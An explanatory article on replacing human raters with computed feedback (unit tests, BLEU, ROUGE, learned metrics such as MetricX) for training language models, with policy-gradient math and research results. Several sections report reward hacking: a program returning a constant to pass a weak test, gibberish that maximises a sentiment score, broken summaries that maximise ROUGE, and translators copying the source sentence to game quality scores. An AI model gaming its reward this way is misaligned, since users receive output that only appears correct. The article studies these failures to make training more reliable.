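# Automatically computed feedback in place of human raters for code and text generation

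## What computed feedback is and how it changes a model's output

A language model writes text or code one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Training on existing text makes the output resemble that text, but doesn't ensure that a summary is accurate or that a program runs. Developers therefore also use feedback on what the model wrote. People can provide this feedback by rating outputs. A program can also provide it, for example by measuring how much a translation overlaps with a professional one, compiling code, running tests on it or checking a proof. Feedback is computed when a program produces it without a person judging the output.

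Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) briefly discussed computed feedback in *SELF-REFINE*, a paper on having a single language model draft an answer, criticise the draft and revise it. Reviewing earlier work, they noted that human feedback is costly and that several groups had used a scalar reward, a single number that says how good an output is, as a surrogate for it. They named compilers and Wikipedia edits as alternative sources for particular domains. They were loose about what counts as a surrogate. Their examples of scalar rewards include a model that Bai and colleagues trained on people's preferences, which predicts what a rater would say. They also include CodeRL, a code-writing system that learns from unit tests, which run code on a known input, record what it did and compare the result with the expected one.

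### Why developers look for substitutes

The simplest reason to compute feedback is the number of judgments that training needs. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards whatever earned more. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They considered direct human reward prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so they trained a second network, a reward model, to predict which of two short clips a person would prefer, and used it to score everything else. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

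Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text. Their training runs used 2 million sampled outputs but at most 60,000 human labels. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips. At that pace, two million judgments would take roughly 1,700 to 2,800 hours for one training run. Judging summaries would take even longer, because reading a summary takes more time than watching a two-second clip.

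People also answer slowly. In one version of their experiment, Ziegler and colleagues collected labels while the model trained, so that raters always saw recent outputs, and the software paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule. This made quality control harder, because by the time the labelling company spotted a poor worker, some of that worker's answers might already have shaped the reward model. They concluded that they should have collected labels in batches.

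Human raters also disagree with each other. In that study, two hired labelers picking the best of four samples made the same choice 38% of the time for cheerful story continuations and 46% for summaries, where chance gives 25%. Two of the researchers agreed only about 60% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where raters chose between two summaries and chance gives 50%, labelers agreed 72% of the time. Agreement among researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons.

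Some disagreement among human raters is noise, which collecting more labels reduces. In the same study, the majority choice of three labelers matched the researchers 77% of the time, up from 72%. Other disagreement remains however many ratings are averaged. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to mental-health prompts. Their reliability was between 0.087 and 0.295, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is the usual minimum, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that they were applying different clinical philosophies, each of them coherent. The choice of raters can even determine the result. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict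 on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Scoring with a program removes the noise in human ratings, because the program gives the same output the same score every time unless its tests depend on timing or chance. It doesn't resolve disagreements among experts, such as psychiatrists who differ on how to reply to a suicidal user. Whoever writes a program to score those replies has to build in one of the contested views, and the program will then apply that view to every reply.

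### Numbers, verdicts and messages

Suppose a model writes a function that should return the largest number in a list, but the function crashes on an empty list. Running ten unit tests, one of them with an empty list, produces a score (0.9, because nine of ten passed), a verdict (fail) and a message that gives the error, the line and the input that caused it. A full test report is enough to calculate the score, and the score is enough to determine the verdict, but the verdict alone does not show which line failed. A program that gives verdicts, such as a compiler, a test suite or a proof checker, is called a verifier. It can pass an incorrect output (false acceptance) or fail a correct one (false rejection).

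Feedback in any of these forms can train the model, choose among several samples or prompt a revision.

| | Training the model | Choosing among samples | Prompting a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Serves directly as the reward | Ranks the samples | Shows roughly how far off the draft is |
| Verdict | Becomes a reward such as +1 or −1 | Discards the failures | Shows whether another attempt is needed |
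| Message | Needs a rule that turns it into a number, or worked repairs to imitate | Needs a rule that turns it into a ranking | Shows where and why the draft failed |

Only training changes the model. Choosing among outputs uses extra computation to generate more attempts. If each attempt at a program succeeds with probability 0.2, five independent attempts contain at least one success 67% of the time, and a reliable verifier can find it, but the model's success rate per attempt stays at 0.2. Choosing is also vulnerable to flaws in the score. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) reports work by Gao and colleagues in which picking the best-scoring samples exploited errors in a learned reward model about as much as training against that model did.

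In revision, the correctness of the feedback matters most. Madaan and colleagues found that self-criticism barely helped with mathematics. It raised accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and ChatGPT declared that everything looked good in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, accuracy rose by more than five points. In 35 cases they examined where revision had failed, the feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model applied good feedback incorrectly in only 6%.

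More detailed feedback also helps, though less consistently. At reversing the sentiment of a text, models scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic comments and zero with no comments. At making code faster, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. A language model wrote all the comments, and the models tested date from 2023 and are several generations old, so the figures are better evidence of the value of precise feedback than of how a current model would use it.

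### The policy gradient

Training on a reward needs a rule that turns a score into a change in the model. The model in training is called the policy, seen as a probability distribution over possible outputs. Write $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability that it produces output $y$ for a given prompt, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, and $r(y)$ for the reward. The quantity to raise is the average reward:

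$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)$$

Its gradient is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises $J$ fastest. The reward of a fixed output does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient acts on the probabilities alone:

$$\nabla J=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y)$$

Nobody can sum over every possible program. But calculus gives $\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$, and with that substitution the sum becomes an average over outputs that the policy itself produces:

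$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\big]$$

This is the policy gradient. To use it, we sample some outputs, score each one, and shift the parameters to make each output more likely in proportion to its score. The derivation never differentiates the reward function $r$, so a compiler or a test suite, which has no useful derivative, can supply the reward.

As it stands the rule is wasteful. If every reward is positive, every sampled output gets a push upwards, bad ones included, and only over many samples do the good ones win. The remedy is a baseline $b$, a reward against which to compare each sample. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, because probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero:

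$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

The update then uses $r(y)-b$, often called the advantage. It makes outputs more likely if they score above the baseline and less likely if they score below it.

Suppose a model has just three candidate programs, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only C passes its tests, so the rewards are −1, −1 and +1, and the mean reward, which serves as the baseline, is −0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = −0.6. The parameters are the three logits, raw scores that the model turns into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The exact gradient for each logit is the program's probability times its advantage, and a step of size 1 adds that product to the logit.

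| Program | Probability | Reward | Reward minus mean | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.20 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.30 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.12 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.20 | +1 | +1.6 | +0.32 | 0.29 |

Program C's probability becomes 0.2 × e^0.32 ≈ 0.275, or 0.29 after rescaling. The mean reward rises from −0.6 to about −0.42. Program A is still the most likely output even though it fails, and more steps are needed to displace it.

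Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the programs, but without a baseline it makes the multipliers 9, 9 and 11, so a single unlucky sample of A would make A much more likely. With the mean as the baseline, the multipliers are still −0.4, −0.4 and +1.6.

Real training differs in two respects. First, developers cannot list all outputs, so they estimate the gradient from samples. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a convenient baseline for each sample, which is the average reward of the other outputs generated for the same prompt. Second, the output is a string of tokens, and the logarithm of its probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. The simplest algorithms therefore attach the same advantage to every token of a program, whether or not it is in a faulty line. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used refinement, trains an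 extra network to estimate a separate value for each token and limits the incentive to change the model greatly in one update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the extra network and uses the average reward over a group of samples as its baseline.

### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

Policy-gradient training pushes a model toward higher reward, whatever the reward measures. This can lead to reward hacking, where the model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. If the only test for the list function uses the list 3, 7, 2, then a program that always returns 7 earns full reward. In *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues (2024) rightly say that overlap with a reference program is a poor guide to whether code works, and that tests measure this more directly. But they go too far in saying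 that programs that pass their unit tests can count as functionally correct, because passing only shows that a program behaves correctly on the tested inputs.

In an early example from text generation, Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a model using a classifier that estimated how positive a passage sounded. Without any constraint, the model continued a love scene with high-scoring gibberish: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

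Their restraint was the KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the trained model drifts from its starting version. With $\rho$ for the starting model and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the reward becomes

$$R(y)=r(y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

The deduction is large when the trained model gives an output a much higher probability than the starting model did. The average log ratio over the trained model's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In the example, C's probability rose from 0.20 to 0.29, a log ratio of 0.37, so with $\beta=1$ its reward falls from 1 to 0.63.

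The penalty also determines the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion. Under this best policy, each output's probability is its starting probability times $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. For program C, that gives a final probability of 0.23 when $\beta$ is 10, 0.65 when it is 1, and almost 1 when it is 0.1. Ziegler and colleagues often varied $\beta$ instead, raising it when the drift exceeded a target and lowering it when the drift fell short. Their target for cheerful continuations was 10 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. At that distance, a typical output is about 22,000 times as likely under the trained model as under the original.

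The penalty mostly keeps the text fluent and does not repair a reward that measures the wrong thing. With the penalty in place, the model that Ziegler and colleagues trained on the sentiment classifier wrote normal sentences, but in 77% of contexts labelers preferred a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons. Training on human ratings led to a different problem in the same study. The summarizer trained on them copied whole sentences from news articles 98% of the time, yet labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 84% of comparisons. The researchers suspected that some labelers checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy.

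Rare but very large scoring errors are another weak spot, as *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* explains. Suppose one nonsensical output in a million receives a score of 1,000. Raising its probability to 1% increases the divergence by only about 0.08 nats and the mean reward by 10, so even a strong penalty would not prevent it. If verdicts are worth +1 or −1, the same shift could add at most 0.02 to the mean reward. That bound may be part of why Lambert's 2026 *Lecture 10* calls verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models. It does not protect against the function that always returns 7, which still receives +1 every time.

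Developers who train on verdicts, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), now often drop the penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among recent systems trained without it. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set $\beta$ to zero. By then they were more worried about conversations of twenty or more turns, where the version of the model that generates the samples drifts away from the version that learns from them.

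Automated training can also go wrong because of an ordinary coding error. While tidying their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

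### Sparse rewards

A reward is sparse when most outputs earn the same low value and the model gets no feedback until the output is complete. Pass/fail verdicts on hard problems are sparse. In the three-program example, the push on the correct program's logit equals $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its current probability. The push falls from 0.32 at $p=0.2$ to about 0.02 at $p=0.01$, so the model learns slowly when it rarely produces the correct program, which is when it most needs to learn.

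Suppose programs are scored only as pass or fail, and the model writes a correct one once in a hundred attempts. If the developers draw eight samples, all eight fail 92% of the time. Each sample's score then equals the average of the others, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the batch. When a success does appear, the update is large and depends on luck. Lambert's textbook gives this as the reason gradient estimates vary more when rewards are sparse. A score with intermediate values, such as the share of tests passed, helps by separating a near miss from a hopeless attempt, but it also rewards near misses, which may be worthless to a user.

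### Ratings from language models, and the human work that remains

Many developers now ask one language model to rate another's output. Although a language model is a program, its rating differs from a computed check such as a test suite, which applies a rule that anyone can read and rerun by hand. The model learned to judge from human writing and often from human preferences, and no written rule determines its rating. *Bridging the Gap* treats such ratings separately, as AI feedback. Madaan and colleagues used GPT-4 as a proxy for human preference and reported correspondence with people of 82% on reversing sentiment, 71% on dialogue and 68% on inventing acronyms. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that language models showed strong biases when labelling preferences, and that these biases differed between models. A classifier for a single property, such as toxicity, is a borderline case because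 it also learned from examples but is frozen, narrow and easy to test against new labels.

All of these signals still depend on human work. Computed feedback moves that work from judging each output to stating beforehand what a good output is. Someone has to choose the inputs and expected results of every unit test, or write the formal specification that a proof must meet. Even the Wikipedia edits in Madaan's passage are reused corrections that people made for other readers. A test that takes an hour to write can check millions of outputs, but a mistake in it can affect the feedback on all of them.

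Spending on human labour has not shrunk either. Zhu and Kang point out in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that reinforcement learning on verifiable answers needs people, often experts, to supply the problems and answers. They cite a Bloomberg report that Scale AI, which ran the labelling for Ziegler and colleagues, took in about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. According to *the sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on the data industry, each skill a model acquires depends on at least hundreds of experts who write example answers and scoring guides.

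How much code or text a given amount of human work can cover depends on the feedback signal. People define a compiler's language rules once, and the compiler can then check any program in that language. A sentiment classifier needs thousands of labelled passages, but can then score unlabelled text. A score that measures overlap with a reference translation needs a human translation of every sentence on which the model trains.

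## Similarity scores as rewards in translation and summarization

Translators and editors have produced millions of translations and summaries. A program can therefore score a model's output by how many words and phrases it shares with a human translation or summary of the same text, called the reference. BLEU and ROUGE are the best-known of these scores. Researchers used them to evaluate systems for more than a decade before using them as rewards to train neural networks.

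### How BLEU and ROUGE measure overlap

BLEU, the older of the two, dates from 2002 and comes from translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram earns credit at most as often as the reference contains it, so repeating "the" ten times doesn't help. A very short output could still reach high precision, so a brevity penalty (BP) lowers the score of any output shorter than the reference. With $c$ for the length of the output and $r$ for the length of the reference, the usual form is

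$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4},\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c\le r\end{cases}$$

ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, began as a measure of recall, which is the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

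Suppose the reference is "the drug did not reduce the risk of a heart attack". One model writes "the drug did reduce the risk of a heart attack", which reverses the meaning. Another writes "the medicine failed to lower the chance of a heart attack", which is correct.

| | Reversed meaning | Correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single words | 10 of 10 | 6 of 11 |
| Matching pairs | 8 of 9 | 3 of 10 |
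| Matching triples | 6 of 8 | 2 of 9 |
| Matching runs of four | 4 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.90 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The false sentence scores much higher than the paraphrase on both metrics. BLEU accepts several references at once, and a second reference with different wording would raise the paraphrase's score, but the missing "not" would still barely lower the false sentence's score.

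### Training word by word, grading by the sentence

Training on such crude scores was appealing because the standard method had a defect. Developers trained translation models to predict each word of the reference from the reference's own earlier words. In use, a model has to continue from the words it has already written, including any mistakes, which it was not trained to do. Because of this mismatch, which researchers call exposure bias, one early error can lead to several more.

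Word-by-word training also doesn't account for how bad a wrong sentence is. It raises the probability of the reference but never compares two imperfect translations, although one may be nearly right and the other nonsense. Yet researchers then graded the finished sentences with BLEU, which does rank imperfect translations. Training with a policy gradient removes this mismatch because the model generates whole sentences and learns from their scores, which is possible because the method doesn't need a derivative of the reward.

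Ranzato and colleagues trained text generators this way in 2015. Their method, MIXER, needed an additional network to estimate the baseline.

### Self-critical sequence training

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, removed that extra network. Their model wrote captions for photographs, and for each photograph it produced two. It sampled one at random from its probabilities, and it wrote the other greedily, taking the likeliest word at every step. The greedy caption is what the finished system would show a user, and its score serves as the baseline. With $y^s$ for the sampled caption and $\hat y$ for the greedy one, the update follows

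$$\big(r(y^s)-r(\hat y)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^s)$$

If the greedy caption scores 0.9, a sample that scores 1.1 becomes more likely, with a weight of +0.2, and one that scores 0.6 becomes less likely, with a weight of −0.3. So a sample becomes more likely only if it scores higher than the caption the system would currently write. The comparison requires one more pass through the model.

In a comparison over four random seeds, this baseline scored 113.8 on CIDEr, a captioning metric that gives rare n-grams more weight. A learned baseline scored 113.2, and the policy gradient without a learned baseline scored 110.4. The gain over a learned baseline like MIXER's was therefore small, and simplicity was probably the better reason to switch. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020) reports that the method spread to video captioning, summarization and speech recognition,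 and introduces a baseline that worked better than the greedy output without extra computation.

Rennie and colleagues also tried each of four scores separately as the reward. One of them, METEOR, gives credit for synonyms and shared word stems as well as exact matches.

| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| Reward: CIDEr | 106.3 | 31.9 | 54.3 | 25.5 |
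| Reward: BLEU | 94.4 | 33.2 | 53.9 | 24.6 |
| Reward: ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 31.6 | 55.4 | 24.5 |
| Reward: METEOR | 80.5 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 25.9 |

Each score was highest for the model trained on it. Training on CIDEr also raised the other three scores, which suggests some general improvement. Training on METEOR raised only the METEOR score and lowered the other three below their starting values, yet by METEOR alone that model would have ranked best of the five.

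The reward also had a loophole at first because the program did not count the end-of-sentence marker as a word. Trivial fragments such as "with a" dominated the gains, even though the version of CIDEr used had safeguards against gaming. Once the program counted the marker, an unfinished caption lost much of its reward and the fragments disappeared.

### What human raters preferred

Higher scores are useful only if readers notice the difference, and *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) tested whether they do in translation. The researchers trained English-to-French models word by word on 36 million sentence pairs, then refined them by reinforcement learning. BLEU gives a single sentence zero if it has no matching run of four words, so they replaced it with GLEU, a related score that pools all n-grams of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall. They used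 the mean reward of 15 sampled translations as the baseline and kept some word-by-word training during reinforcement learning for stability.

The human comparison used a system that combined eight models. Refinement raised its BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16. Raters fluent in both languages then scored translations of 500 sentences side by side, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect. The average was 4.46 before refinement and 4.44 after. Human translations averaged 4.82.

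The researchers offered three explanations: the sample was small, the gain in BLEU was small, and BLEU may not match quality as people see it. An older phrase-based system in the same comparison had a BLEU of 37.0 and a human score of 3.87. From that system to the unrefined neural one, the human score rose by roughly 0.18 points per BLEU point. At that rate, the refinement should have raised the human score by about 0.14. The result makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. Google's team was doubtful enough to leave reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

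Changing how the system searched for its best translation achieved some of the gain in BLEU without reinforcement learning. When the researchers corrected for length and penalised source words left untranslated, BLEU on their development set rose from 30.3 to 31.4. The same adjustments raised the score of a model refined with reinforcement learning only from 32.0 to 32.2.

In summarization, training on the score visibly harmed the summaries. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used the self-critical method with ROUGE-L as the reward. They then showed raters different models' summaries of 100 randomly chosen news articles, side by side and without identifying the models. Five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article.

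| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores wrote the worst summaries by a wide margin. One of its summaries, of a motor-racing story, scored 50 on ROUGE-1, the highest of the three models, but ended with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." Scattered words from the article can match words in the reference, and ROUGE-L doesn't measure whether they form sentences. When the researchers used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead of ROUGE-L, summaries ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

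To remedy this, they minimised a weighted sum of the reinforcement loss and the ordinary word-by-word loss. The second term favours fluent text, much as a KL penalty does. The combined model kept only part of the gain in ROUGE but scored highest on both human ratings. Google had also mixed the two losses, which may be why its translations did not degrade in the same way.

ROUGE had a good reputation because researchers had tested how well it compares systems on average. Its results there match human judgments well, since errors on single summaries cancel out. A training reward has to distinguish good from bad among several summaries of the same article, which is harder. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 individual summaries and found that it could hardly identify the ones people liked. A reward learned from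 the same ratings did significantly better, and models trained on it received higher human ratings than the best existing systems.

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* made the comparison on a larger scale, using Reddit posts and 64,832 human comparisons. When labelers compared two summaries from models trained by imitation, ROUGE agreed with their choice about 57% of the time. For the better summaries from the model trained on human feedback, ROUGE's agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance, while the learned reward model still agreed with labelers 62% of the time.

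They also tested using each score to select summaries. From up to 2,048 samples, they kept the summary that ROUGE or the reward model scored highest, then had people judge the selected summaries. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving quality sooner, and quality peaked at a substantially lower level. Because ROUGE requires a reference summary, this procedure could test the score but could not be deployed as a summarization method.

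The learned reward handled reversed meanings much better than word overlap does. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. It scored improved versions that were shorter above the originals only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred them 76.4% of the time. When the researchers trained hard enough against an earlier version of the reward model, its scores became anti-correlated with human preference. A learned reward delays over-optimization but doesn't prevent it, and this one took thousands of hours of labelers' time.

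### Whether the reward deserves the credit

Even where BLEU rose, the reward may not have caused the rise. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that a model learns only from what it samples. At each position, a trained translation model puts most of its probability on a few words. It mostly samples those words, and as long as rewards are positive, training makes them still more likely. If a better word has low probability, the model seldom samples it and so seldom learns to prefer it.

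The researchers simulated a model choosing one word from a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, with a reward of 2 for the correct token, 1 for the other tokens the model initially ranked in its top ten, and 0 for the rest. The correct token became the top choice within 100,000 training steps only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability barely moved even after a million steps. In their real German-to-English model, the correct token ranked fourth or lower in about half of the cases where the model's first choice was wrong.

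To see whether the reward mattered, they then trained the same translation model twice. Its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with BLEU as the reward, and to 30.72 with a reward of 1 for every output.

A constant reward can change a model even though the average update is zero, because training updates the model one sample at a time. For example, if a model has three possible outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and receives the same reward whichever one it samples, a single step of size 1 raises the probability of the most likely output from 0.50 to 0.60 on average. Which output gains depends partly on chance, but the most likely one is sampled most often. Over many steps the distribution sharpens, an effect that Choshen and colleagues call peakiness. They cite earlier work in which sharpening a text generator's distribution was enough to match the gains from a more elaborate kind of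 training.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, disputed the conclusion. They adapted translation models to a new subject domain and again tried a constant reward. It sharpened the output distribution but raised BLEU by only 0.09 points on average, and training the model on its own translations raised it by only 0.1. They also found that subtracting a baseline helps lower-ranked words move up in the model's ranking.

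These findings are compatible. A model has more to learn from a reward in a new domain, whereas Choshen and colleagues were trying to explain a gain of 0.4 BLEU in a model that had already converged on similar text. Their experiment shows that a rise in the score is weak evidence that a model learned from the reward, unless someone has also trained the model on an uninformative reward for comparison.

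### Learned quality scores as rewards

Translation researchers have since moved from counting shared words to neural networks that predict how a person would rate a translation. The standard form of COMET compares the output with a reference, while a related model, COMET-Kiwi, needs only the source sentence. MetricX works with or without a reference and predicts an error score from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). Scoring without a reference is called quality estimation, and it allows training a translation model without reference translations. The scoring networks learned from human ratings, so they are, like classifiers, a borderline kind of computed feedback.

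*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) gave an early sign of how far learned scores can diverge from word overlap. Training a Japanese-to-English model on BLEURT, another score of this type, raised its BLEURT score from 0.154 to 0.202 but lowered its BLEU score from 28.81 to 20.75. Human raters who compared translations across three language pairs found that the BLEURT-trained models left out less of the meaning, though adequacy improved unevenly. A large fall in BLEU can therefore accompany a real improvement, and a rise does not guarantee one.

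Learned scores have their own blind spots. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) has examples for an English sentence about gymnastics that a model was supposed to translate into Chinese. xCOMET, a newer member of the COMET family, scored a Korean translation at 97.9. MetricX gave one of its best marks to a Chinese version with an invented clause about athletes no longer having to worry about safety. A quality-estimation model could give a perfect score to output that just repeated the source sentence. A person would reject all of these at a glance, but the networks had learned from translation systems' ordinary mistakes, which seldom include answering in the wrong language.

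In some language directions, models trained by reinforcement learning on quality estimation alone exploited these flaws and ended up copying the source. Liu and colleagues added two checks to the reward. If a language-identification program finds the wrong language, the reward is −25, the worst possible. Otherwise the reward is the MetricX score, with its sign flipped so that higher is better, plus 20 times an alignment score. The alignment score is computed by matching words in the source to words of similar meaning in the output. Added material lowers its precision, and omitted material lowers its recall. With this reward and no translated text, they improved an open model that covers 101 languages, and it outperformed its predecessor by a large margin across 1,414 language directions.

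Google's TranslateGemma, a family of open translation models from January 2026, shows how developers now combine such signals. The Google Translate Research Team (2026), in *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, describes two stages. The team first trained general-purpose Gemma 3 models on translations, many of them written by Gemini, Google's larger model. It then applied reinforcement learning with five rewards at once:

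- MetricX, in its reference-free form
- AutoMQM, a model that marks individual errors in a translation
- ChrF, which counts overlapping runs of characters and was the only reward to use a reference
- a language model prompted to mark phrases that no native speaker would write
- a general reward model for reasoning and following instructions

Because AutoMQM marks the faulty words, training can penalise those words in particular instead of spreading one sentence score over every token.

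The team measured the results with MetricX and with COMET22, which it had not used as a reward. Professional translators also evaluated the translations, marking errors by type and severity. The last column below averages the human scores over the ten language pairs they evaluated.

| Model | MetricX (lower is better) | COMET22 (higher is better) | Human error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
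| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 4.04 | 83.1 | 6.4 |
| TranslateGemma, 12 billion | 3.60 | 83.5 | 7.9 |
| TranslateGemma, 27 billion | 3.09 | 84.4 | 5.9 |

At equal size, the new model is better, but by less than its MetricX scores suggest. Its MetricX score improved by 23.5% on average and in all 55 language pairs tested. The error score given by human translators improved by about 9%, and in only seven of ten pairs. From English to German, the MetricX score improved from 1.63 to 1.19, while the translators' score worsened slightly from 2.2 to 2.3. From Japanese to English, the translators found the new model clearly worse, at 13.4 against 11.6, because it got names wrong.

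The smaller TranslateGemma model, with 12 billion parameters, is the more worrying case. Both automatic scores rank it above the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but the translators rated it worse in seven of the ten language pairs, equal in one and better in two. The team calls it competitive with the larger model, which overstates how well the translators rated it.

MetricX may have overrated these models, because the team had already used it to select source sentences, pick the best of 128 candidate translations for the training data and provide the reward before using it to evaluate the results. The human and automatic tests are not directly comparable, since they used different texts and different sets of languages, and the report does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the earlier stage. Still, the direction of the difference fits a systematic study of "metric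 interference", cited by Liu and colleagues, in which choosing translations with one score distorted that score and related ones as measures of quality. COMET22 agreed with MetricX on the smaller model, which is a reason not to treat a second learned score as an independent check.

### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

After two decades of criticism, BLEU has unexpectedly found new use outside translation. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether it could replace the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. They took about 900 conversations in which users had chosen between two answers, and used strong language models to write reference answers. They then predicted that users would prefer the answer with the higher BLEU score. With five references, this prediction was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% or 77.6% for a reward model with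 27 billion parameters (the paper gives both figures) and 65.1% for always picking the longer answer.

Agreement depended on the quality of the references. With one reference from a leading model of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreement was above 72%. With one from a model with half a billion parameters, it was 60.9%, lower than when judging by length.

They then trained three small models on 5,000 prompts, chosen because the untrained models' answers to them had low BLEU scores. About 45% of the reference answers in the pool came from people and the rest from language models. The figures below are averages over four benchmarks, in which another language model judged the answers.

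| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

The random reward is the kind of control needed in the dispute over peakiness. Random rewards have raised some Qwen models' scores in mathematics, but here they did almost nothing for the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains came from BLEU. The Qwen models also learned more from the BLEU reward than from imitating the same references, so their gains did not come only from seeing good answers. In the experiment, computing BLEU was up to 48 times faster than running the 8-billion-parameter reward model.

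The human evidence is more limited. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers, one from the BLEU-trained model and one from the model trained with a reward model, without knowing which was which. The first judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the second in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the other model's answer almost half the time. The results are enough to show that BLEU training did not produce gibberish, but not that the two methods are equal.

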